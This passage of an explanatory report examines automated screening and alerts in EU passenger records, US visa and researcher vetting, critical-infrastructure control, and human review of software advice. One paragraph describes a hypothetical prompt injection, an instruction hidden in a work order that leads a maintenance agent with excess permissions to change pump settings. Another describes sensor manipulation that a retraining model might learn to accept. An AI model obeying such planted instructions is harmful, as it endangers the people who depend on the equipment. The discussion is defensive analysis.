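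The totals also combine matches with wanted people, which start from an existing suspicion, and matches with travel patterns, which may not. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of the 5,900 flags in 2019 were wanted-person matches and reviewers confirmed 900 of them, they would have confirmed only 200 of the 3,900 pattern matches, or about 5%. The combined totals could therefore hide a very poor search for unknown offenders behind a useful search for fugitives. Separate figures for each kind of match would show whether they do.

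Booking data is also a weak basis for matching names. The Commission noted that airlines might have to collect every passenger's date of birth to improve its quality. As with sanctions, a reviewer who has only a name will struggle to tell an innocent traveller from a listed one.

The Commission's case for the system rests on examples from national authorities. In one, a passenger with 4 kg of heroin matched criteria that officials had written after arresting other smugglers. In another, criteria flagged someone who might have been going to a terrorist training camp, and authorities later confirmed the person's links to a violent extremist group. These cases show that the criteria can find people the police would have missed, but they don't show how many harmless travellers officials examined for each success. The Commission said that it was often impossible to isolate what passenger records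 had contributed to an investigation.

### What the EU's highest court allowed

A Belgian human-rights group challenged the law, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read strict limits into it. Countries may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. They may not screen all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and they may not keep every passenger's data for five years.

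The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. Its other reason was that AI can be so opaque that nobody can explain why a passenger was matched, in which case a reviewer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court.

The two objections do not rule out exactly the same systems. Suppose a developer trains a model on past smuggling cases, officials approve it, and it stays unchanged until they approve a new version. The model avoids the first objection because its criteria are fixed in advance, but it still fails on the second if it combines hundreds of features in a way that nobody can explain. A short points table with weights derived from the same data might avoid both objections. Some commentators read the judgment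 as a de facto ban on machine learning. If such a table is lawful, that reading goes further than the judgment's wording.

The Court accepted that the many false positives limited the system's suitability, but held that suitability depended essentially on people properly checking each match. A reviewer may forward a match only if something in it could support a reasonable suspicion, and must hold it back if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory. Countries must give reviewers clear, objective criteria and keep records of the checks. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the police must give preference to the reviewer's.

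EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, a response by a network of digital-rights groups, argues that five wrong matches in six should have been ample evidence that the method is unsuitable. The error rate alone does not show this. If a reviewer discards a booking after a few minutes, the passenger suffers little harm, and even an alert that is usually wrong can justify such a check. The argument is stronger against collecting everyone's data, because that also intrudes on the 99.4% of passengers whom the software never flagged.

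An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that the judgment contains many standards for future security laws. Governments have been slow to apply those standards even to the law it concerned. Nearly three years after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) urged countries to amend their laws as soon as possible. The board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also wanted facts to support the choice of whom to target before any screening starts, and said that an officer's purely subjective expectation was not enough.

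The Commission is now evaluating the directive. Meanwhile, The Brussels Times' *EU expands Passenger Name Record data-sharing to Iceland and Switzerland* reports that agreements with those two countries have entered into force, adding to the EU's existing agreements with the United States, Canada, Britain and others.

### AI and the visas of foreign students

In March 2025 Axios reported, citing State Department officials, that the department was starting an AI-assisted programme called "Catch and Revoke". The department would use it to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas or other groups the United States lists as terrorist. Officials would also look at news reports of protests.

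The government has said more about the results than about the method. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said later that month that he might have revoked more than 300 visas. In August the department said it had revoked over 6,000 student visas that year, mostly for overstaying or breaking the law, including 200 to 300 for support for terrorism. These figures do not show how many cases AI identified, or whether it identified them correctly.

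Court evidence has established more about the role of human analysts than about that of AI. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, a Homeland Security official testified that his staff had reviewed thousands of protesters' names, most from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. The analysts then wrote reports on far fewer people. In September the judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their political speech. The ruling documents harm from the policy but does not show that AI selected the people affected.

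Rubio argues that a visa is a privilege and that the government may withdraw it if officials would have refused it had they known about the visitor's conduct. Free-speech groups reply that software cannot reliably tell support for terrorism from support for Palestinians, or a quotation from an endorsement. Three labour unions that sued in October 2025 also alleged that the monitoring had made their members afraid to post. Better software would not answer that complaint, because even a system that read every post correctly could have the same effect.

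The clearest documented case of harm from automated matching is a separate operation in spring 2025. Officials told a federal court that staff had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and found some 6,400 matches. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then terminated thousands of records in the system that tracks students' legal status. Some of the students had faced only a minor charge that a court later dismissed. Students won dozens of temporary court orders, and the government restored the records in late April.

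There is no sign that this search used AI. It flagged about 0.5% of the students, close to the share of air passengers that European software flagged in 2019. European staff had to review each match before passing it on, and they rejected four out of five. In the American case, however, many students learned that they had lost their status before they had any chance to explain an old arrest. A student who then leaves the country may miss a term or lose a job, even if the record is later restored.

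ICE also uses tools that score people or generate leads. Its "Hurricane Score" uses machine learning to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely someone in its monitoring programme is to abscond. In January 2026, 404 Media described ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps possible targets for deportation and gives a confidence score for each person's address. Neither score measures how dangerous a person is, and an officer who treats it as a threat rating would be misreading it. A wrong address could also send officers to a stranger's home.

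### Vetting researchers by computer

Research agencies want to know whether the scientists they fund have undisclosed ties to a rival government. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in a May 2025 report that the department had not asked for enough staff to check more than 27,000 academic awards. It had two overseers, who would have had about nine minutes for each award if they had divided the work and done nothing else for a year.

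A January 2026 directive required the Pentagon's digital and AI office to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to create a common database of research grants. The directive documents a decision to automate, but not which model the department uses or how well it works.

Automation would fix only part of the problem. The inspector general found that about 80% of the sampled Air Force transactions lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. Software can flag a missing form but can't supply the information it would have contained. The time available for human review would also depend on how many awards the software flagged. Two full-time reviewers could spend over seven hours on each case if it flagged 2% of the awards, but about an hour and a half if it flagged 10%.

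David Cattler, who until September led the agency that screens people for security clearances, told Military Times that automated tools can help analysts find real problems among large numbers of alerts, many of them duplicates, but that people should judge context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would limit AI to laborious tasks, such as comparing the organisations on a disclosure form with lists of banned ones, and have people decide what any links mean.

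A congressional report shows what can go wrong at that second step. In September 2025, a House committee alleged that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. The committee used AI tools for some of the work. According to Military Times, the report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine papers, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The report also treated a paper by a Chinese military-affiliated author as Pentagon-funded because it referred to work that the US military had paid for.

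The committee declined to comment, and nobody has shown that AI caused either mistake. Two mistakes also do not establish an error rate for 1,400 papers. They still matter because the Pentagon's January directive also ordered a year-long "damage assessment" that includes cases the committee flagged.

People made similar mistakes under the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. About 30% of its 77 cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding, but often the ties did not exist or the academics had no duty to disclose them. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Military Times that investigators had confused co-authorship with direct contact, and old ties with current ones. Software trained on publication records could make the same errors.

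Some agencies publish their standards. The Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* helps Pentagon officials decide how to respond to a proposal's risks, and the rules do not allow them to refuse funding merely because someone co-wrote a paper with a scientist in China. But the Pentagon will not disclose the criteria and weights used in its threat assessments, whether made by people or software. The Energy Department does not publish a risk matrix, according to a guide from the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

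Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the Transportation Department is using AI to look for links between research grant applicants and potential adversaries. In *Research Security* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, called on funding agencies to assess their safeguards against discrimination.

### Guilt by association

Software that scores people by their co-authors or contacts can make almost anyone look suspicious. Suppose that 1% of researchers are already flagged, at random. A scientist with 30 co-authors has a 26% chance of having worked with at least one flagged person (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the software also counts the co-authors' co-authors, and this brings the total to 300 people, the chance of a link to a flagged person rises to 95%.

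The problem gets worse if the software turns each link into a new flag. In the example, about 27% of researchers would have a flag after one round, and nearly all would after a second. Real networks are more clustered than this one, so flags would spread fastest through certain fields and communities, such as scientists who trained in China and still work with former classmates.

Links can still be useful evidence, and searches that begin with a known suspect rely on them. Their value depends on the kind of link. A payment from a military laboratory during a grant period is specific, and an investigator can check it. A shared byline on a paper with 40 authors is weaker evidence, because the two people may never have spoken.

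Travel and research data can also reveal nationality or religion without naming either. The European Commission argued in 2020 that passenger information units cannot design criteria based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, because they block that data. The Court of Justice of the European Union set a stricter test, under which even a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.

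A system that deletes data on ethnicity can still flag a minority disproportionately. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 passengers belong to a minority. One in five of them books through a small family travel agency, compared with one in 50 of the others. A rule that flags these bookings selects 2,000 people from the minority and 1,800 others. The minority makes up 10% of passengers but 53% of those flagged, even if its members are no more likely to commit a crime. To detect this, an auditor needs some of the ethnicity information that the system deletes. A separate survey of a sample of flagged passengers could provide it.

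Flags also move between agencies. The Automated Targeting System lets users search many databases at once and see the results together. If one agency's suspicion leads a second to open a file and a third to refuse a visa, an officer may see three entries and mistake them for three independent warnings.

An older case of human error shows how one agency's mistaken flag can affect decisions elsewhere. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police detained her at San Francisco airport the following January, and the State Department later revoked her visa. The judge who established the mistake in 2014 compared such a record to a bad credit report that never goes away. If every copy of a flag included its original source and date, a correction could reach all the copies.

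### Are scores fairer than hunches?

Without software, officers still have to choose whom to stop. One officer may distrust a nervous traveller and another may not notice the nervousness, so the outcome depends partly on which queue the traveller joined. A written rule applies the same test in every queue, and an auditor can read it, test it on past cases and change it everywhere at once, which isn't possible with an officer's hunch.

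The European Court had a similar aim when it required clear review criteria to ensure uniform practice. Some evidence also comes from courts. In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges' bail decisions in New York City and estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could have reduced crime by up to 25% without jailing more people.

But a system can treat everyone consistently and still be wrong. In 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had changed its software for assessing detained immigrants so that it no longer recommended releasing anyone. The tool, which used fixed rules, then no longer distinguished dangerous people from harmless ones. Scores may also reflect the hunches they are supposed to replace. Officers' experience is one source of the Automated Targeting System's rules, so a prejudice that once affected one officer's queue can affect every airport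 when it becomes a rule.

An experiment could compare how well software and customs officers choose which travellers to inspect. At a set of airports, officers would fully inspect 1,000 travellers chosen by software, 1,000 chosen by officers and 1,000 chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group. If they found contraband on 60, 40 and five travellers respectively, the software would have done better than the officers, and both would have done better than random selection. Breaking down the results by nationality would show whether either method chose some nationalities more often but found contraband on them less often. Having several officers assess the same files would show how much their judgements differ.

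This works for smuggling because a search usually shows whether someone was smuggling. Research agencies could run a similar test on undisclosed funding, since investigators can check payments and contracts. But a few thousand inspections would reveal little about terrorism, because it is too rare and a traveller's intentions are too hard to establish. For visas revoked over speech, before anyone can measure the accuracy of the State Department's software, the department has to define support for terrorism precisely enough for two people reading the same post to agree on whether it qualifies.

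## How AI controls and defends critical infrastructure

Power grids, water systems and transport networks also depend on software that raises alerts and responds to them. The software assesses machines and network traffic rather than people, but a mistake can still harm people if the response cuts off a service that thousands rely on.

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as circuit breakers, pumps and traffic lights. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. Companies that sell AI security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it.

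### From advice to automatic action

AI can advise the people who run the equipment, adjust it within limits engineers have set, or act by itself, for example by disconnecting a machine or isolating part of a network.

| Degree of involvement | Uses that CISA describes | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Models detect early signs of a fault, predict maintenance needs or forecast the grid's frequency | Mislead an operator, who may still notice |
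| Adjustment within limits | Small models in local controllers balance loads | Run equipment badly, but only as far as the limits allow |
| Automatic action | Controllers keep equipment in a safe state, and security software defends networks | Cut off a healthy machine before anyone notices |

CISA lists kinds of AI use, which it describes as a mix of established and potential applications, but it doesn't identify particular deployments or operators. It does say that some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models and that manufacturers increasingly build AI into their devices. An operator may acquire AI simply by replacing an old controller.

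Falcon, software from the US security company CrowdStrike, uses machine-learning models on customers' computers to identify and stop attacks automatically.

Language models mostly work in the business networks above the control systems, using data exported from those systems. CISA advises that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information.

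Using AI only for advice is the least risky use, but mistakes can still be costly. CISA gives a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If the model wrongly predicts a failure, the company may replace a healthy part too early. The example includes numerical targets for the benefits, such as 25% less downtime, but not for errors. It requires only that false alarms be "rare" and sets no figure for missed failures, which could do more damage.

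### A false alarm at a substation

A protective action can do harm because it takes equipment out of service, and the rest of the system has to operate without it. Suppose two substations, East and West, each supply 20,000 homes and can each carry 60 MW. A supplier's update to East's controller changes the pattern of messages it sends. The cyber-defence software mistakes the new pattern for an intrusion and disconnects the controller from the network.

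| Time | What happens | Load at East | Load at West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | The software isolates East's controller. Power still flows, but the control room loses East's readings and remote switches | 40 MW, unseen | 40 MW |
| 17:10 | Fearing an attack, operators use switches outside East to move some of its customers to West | 25 MW, unseen | 55 MW |
| 17:45 | Evening demand has risen by 20%. Operators cut off 6 MW, about 2,500 homes, to protect West's transformers | 30 MW, unseen | 66 MW, cut to 60 MW |
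| 18:30 | A crew reaches East and finds no intruder | 30 MW | 60 MW |
| 19:00 | The crew has checked the controller's software and restarted it. Operators reconnect the 2,500 homes to East | 36 MW | 60 MW |

East had plenty of spare capacity throughout, but nobody in the control room could see it.

The 2,500 homes lost power for an hour and a quarter, or 3,125 home-hours. Suppose a real intruder could have blacked out all of East's 20,000 homes for six hours, or 120,000 home-hours, and that isolating the controller would have prevented this. Under the rule for acting on an alert, isolating the controller at once is worthwhile only if the probability of a real intrusion is at least 3,125 / (3,125 + 120,000), or about 2.5%. This means no more than 38 false alarms for each real intrusion.

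If a real intrusion occurs once in ten years, a system that raises one false alarm a year easily meets the threshold, because 1 in 11 of its alerts is correct. A system that raises one a week has a precision of about 0.2%, and over the ten years it would take more than 13 times as many home-hours from customers as it saved. CISA asks operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and in this example the decision depends on that comparison.

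A narrower response would do less harm. If the software blocked commands to East's controller but let its readings out, operators could see the spare capacity and keep everyone supplied, unless an intruder had already falsified the readings. Operators could also check the maintenance log before isolating anything. Checking first is better if it takes ten minutes and an intruder would need an hour to do damage.

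### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, Falcon itself caused an outage. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field. When a new rule required a specific value there, the software tried to read a value that did not exist. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

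CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million devices, a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes caused major disruption at organisations including hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, but ten days later about 99% of the usual number were back online.

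The faulty file contained no AI. It held rules that CrowdStrike's engineers write and that the company describes as "separate and distinct" from its AI. CrowdStrike had a commercial interest in clearing its AI of blame, but the mistake it describes is an ordinary programming error, and Microsoft published its own analysis of the crash.

The case shows how one mistake in security software can disable millions of machines if every customer receives an update at once. A supplier that distributed a new AI model this way would run the same risk. The case does not show whether AI makes such mistakes more likely. CrowdStrike shipped its AI models in full software releases, which were tested more extensively than the rule files.

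### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The outage lasted 16 hours in some parts of Spain and up to 12 hours in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

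The blackout spread through reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When one of these plants disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and automatic protection disconnected other plants.

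According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a disconnection near Granada removed 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW began to disconnect across several provinces. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but they had been built mainly to handle power shortages and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage.

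Each plant's protection was meant to save its own equipment. But some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left almost no margin, because Spain let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times, and some plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage.

Too little automation was also a cause. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automatic control.

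None of the causes in the panel's root-cause tree involves AI. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*, ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas said nothing in the panel's earlier findings pointed to a cyber-attack. But the blackout shows that automatic decisions that make sense for each machine can still bring down the system the machines share. AI controllers could do the same if many ran the same model and reacted alike. This case is no basis for estimating how likely that is. Well-designed software might equally have warned operators that the voltage margin was shrinking.

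### Errors that AI adds

A machine-learned model depends on its training data and may perform badly when conditions change, for instance after a factory alters its production process. CISA calls this gradual loss of accuracy "drift". Rare emergencies are even harder for a model to handle because the data contain few of them. The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by high voltage, so a model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of that kind.

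Attackers can also manipulate the readings that a model relies on. Suppose an attacker makes a pressure sensor on a water main read 1% lower each week, and the controller pumps harder to keep the reading at 5 bar. After 30 weeks the real pressure is about 6.8 bar, but the sensor still shows 5. The pumps use more power, which could reveal the attack, but a model that retrains on recent data may learn to treat the increase as normal. False readings can also cause a controller with a fixed rule to make mistakes, but they don't change the rule.

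Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it, which they would need if the model failed. Restarting the grid after the Iberian blackout was difficult even for working professionals. Local attempts failed in several Spanish regions, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The panel did not attribute this to AI or to a loss of skill, but it recommended that grid companies train together for such restarts at least every three years.

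AI agents also create risks when they have more permissions than they need. An agent that schedules pump maintenance has to read vibration data and edit a calendar. If it can also change the pump's settings, an attacker could hide an instruction to do so in a work order. CISA lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the risks of AI in operational technology. It has not documented such an attack on a pump or a grid, so the harm remains hypothetical.

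### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

The strongest protection against a model's mistakes is a safety system that does not use the model or its data. On the water main, a mechanical relief valve set to open at 6 bar would release the pressure in the 19th week, whatever the sensor reported. A limit on the pump's speed that the controller cannot override could also stop the attack. But engineers have to coordinate such limits across a network, or protecting one machine may overload another.

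If an AI system only gives advice, CISA prefers that data flow only one way, out of the control network. An attacker who takes over the model then has no route back to the equipment. This also limits what an agent with excessive permissions can do.

CISA wants operators to be able to switch AI features off and return to conventional automation or manual control. It recommends training staff to check a model's output against other sensors or against what they can see and hear. Operators also need a fallback because a supplier may withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June 2026.

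CISA also advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. That is sensible when a decision can wait, but in Spain only 24 seconds passed between the first major disconnection and the loss of the lines to France, too little time for any operator to review each step. The automatic reactors that the panel recommended don't need AI, because a fixed rule can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a set level. CISA likewise asks operators to consider whether an established technology would work before they choose AI.

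Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. If it had sent the faulty file to only 1% of the 8.5 million devices that crashed, 85,000 would have crashed. But the other 99% must wait longer for protection against a new attack.

A staged rollout also mainly catches faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike introduced the mismatched fields in February 2024, and several rules of that type worked before one exposed the error in July. A grid model that fails only during a rare voltage surge could pass every stage in calm weather. CISA therefore recommends testing first on separate equipment, where engineers can create unusual conditions without endangering anyone.

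### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act classes some infrastructure AI as high-risk, but it exempts systems used exclusively for national security. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage their risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the systems for human oversight, accuracy and resistance to attack. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must keep logs.

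These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable a few days before that date. The duties for infrastructure safety components now start on 2 December 2027, the date that AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives for this class of system in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that a system in use before December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. But public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install a model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new duties.

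The class is also narrow. The European Commission published its interpretation in May 2026, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft covers only AI that directly protects the physical integrity of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A government must also have designated the organisation using the AI as a "critical entity", so the same software can be high-risk at one company and not at another.

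The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the draft, classifies software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. A model that detects anomalies in grid data is also high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. This distinction is fine enough that two suppliers could describe nearly the same product in these two ways.

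Cybersecurity monitoring for a grid is not high-risk either. The software in the Commission's example only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. Software that automatically isolates a substation controller is different, but the draft excludes any system used solely for cybersecurity. On that reading, the software in the substation example would be exempt from the high-risk duties, even though its mistake cut off 2,500 homes.

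### Has AI caused a serious failure?

Neither CrowdStrike nor the panel on the Iberian blackout blamed AI, and no other public inquiry is known to have attributed a serious failure of a power, water or transport network to it. This is only weak evidence that the systems are safe, because investigators may be unable to tell whether AI contributed to a failure. The Iberian panel worked for nearly a year and published 472 pages, yet Power Magazine reports that 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units quickly reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons.

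Nothing suggests that AI was responsible for those units. If it had been, the panel would have needed a record of the model's inputs and outputs. CISA recommends keeping such logs and giving each AI system an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines. Without these measures, investigators could attribute a failure caused by AI to an equipment fault or an operator's mistake.

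## What human reviewers catch and miss

A person reviewing an AI-assisted decision can catch the software's mistakes only if they have enough time to examine the case, information the software did not already use, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Agencies often defend these decisions by pointing out that a person has the final say, but a reviewer who lacks any of these conditions may simply approve what the software recommends.

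### A minute per alert

Suppose a screening office receives 10,000 alerts a day and has 20 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Together they have 160 hours, or about 58 seconds per alert. If breaks and meetings take up two hours of each shift, they have about 43 seconds. An analyst can compare two dates of birth in that time, but can't trace a company's owners or call a bank.

The table assumes full eight-hour shifts and that 10 of the 10,000 alerts are real.

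| Arrangement | Reviews per day | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst reads each alert | 10,000 | 58 seconds |
| The number of false alerts halves | 5,005 | 115 seconds |
| Two analysts read each alert | 20,000 | 29 seconds |
| False alerts halve and two analysts read each alert | 10,010 | 58 seconds |
| A second analyst reads only the 500 alerts the first wants to act on | 10,500 | 55 seconds |

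Halving the number of false alerts gives analysts about as much extra time as hiring 20 more analysts. Reviewing every alert twice halves the time for each reading, but a second review adds very little work if the office reserves it for cases about to move to a harsher step. The office can also spend more time on some alerts than others. If analysts spend 30 seconds on every alert, they have enough time left to spend another five minutes on 920 of them.

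A second reviewer helps most if the two judge separately. If each wrongly approves 5% of 10,000 false alerts, one reviewer lets about 500 through, while two independent reviewers who must both approve an alert let through about 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and agrees with it nine times out of ten, about 450 get through. Requiring both approvals also means missing more real threats. If each reviewer independently recognises 90% of them, both will approve only 81%.

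Military review has the same staffing problem. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. They want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day of the Iran war, for ten minutes at each of three stages would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large military could find the staff, but it would have to assign them before the campaign began.

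### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A US Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait on 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. The crew had about as long to decide as the analysts in the example. Patriot's software identified targets by criteria that people had programmed, so the case is evidence of harm from older automation, not from machine learning.

The Tornado was descending towards its base when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, the criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The jet's identification system should have answered a coded radio signal to show that it was friendly, but it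 had a fault and did not respond. The crew on the ground saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, followed the rules for self-defence and fired.

All four conditions for a useful review were weak or missing:

- **Time.** If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.
- **Information.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.
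- **Skill.** Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.
- **Authority.** The rules allowed them to fire but did not force them to. However, their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and if the alert had been correct, waiting might have killed them.

Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the software misclassified it as a ballistic missile. Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report.

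The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements with enemy missiles successful and the ninth probably so. It also noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If aircraft had failed to answer the identification signal on 1% of those flights, there would have been about 45 silent friendly flights for each missile. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence of an enemy, and exercises had already shown that the identification system performed poorly.

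The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and asked for more operator control. An Army briefing had similarly recommended running the system manually and making every effort to avoid leaving batteries to operate on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

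Hawley traces the failure to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army drilled crews in routines and often put inexperienced people in key positions, while automation had turned the crews' job into supervising a machine. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

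### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

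Participants with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most.

This pattern doesn't show how often the AI misled people, because changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right. On average, participants got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong.

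Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. On the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, practice scores and trust in AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

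The cadets may have benefited from their training, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment can't prove this. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and they took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap.

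Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so cadets gained nothing by relying on it, although the researchers consider the difference a sign of well-judged trust. An analyst could make the same mistake by relying on a vendor's untested claims.

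These experiments probably understate automation bias in some offices, because participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. Many real reviewers see the software's result first. The experiments also did not test whether people overlook threats when the software raises no alert.

Both studies used a simulated algorithm that only labelled an aircraft as friendly or hostile. A language model also gives reasons, which could make a wrong answer more convincing. A survey also could not reproduce the pressure of a real strike, and evidence from the field is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong.

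### When people reject good advice

People can also do harm by rejecting correct output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and fired.

Their experimental figures for such distrust are probably too high. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%. They describe the analysis as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet it counts 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). A cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected the AI's advice.

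The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the software. A clearer test would count only trials in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right. The experiment supports the finding that cadets follow wrong advice less often than the public, but until someone publishes that count, it provides little evidence of how often either group rejects good advice.

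Distrust can also come from alarm fatigue after hundreds of false alerts. Analysts need information that lets them tell real threats from false ones, because telling them to be more sceptical could make them miss more real threats, and telling them to trust the software could make them approve more false alerts.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

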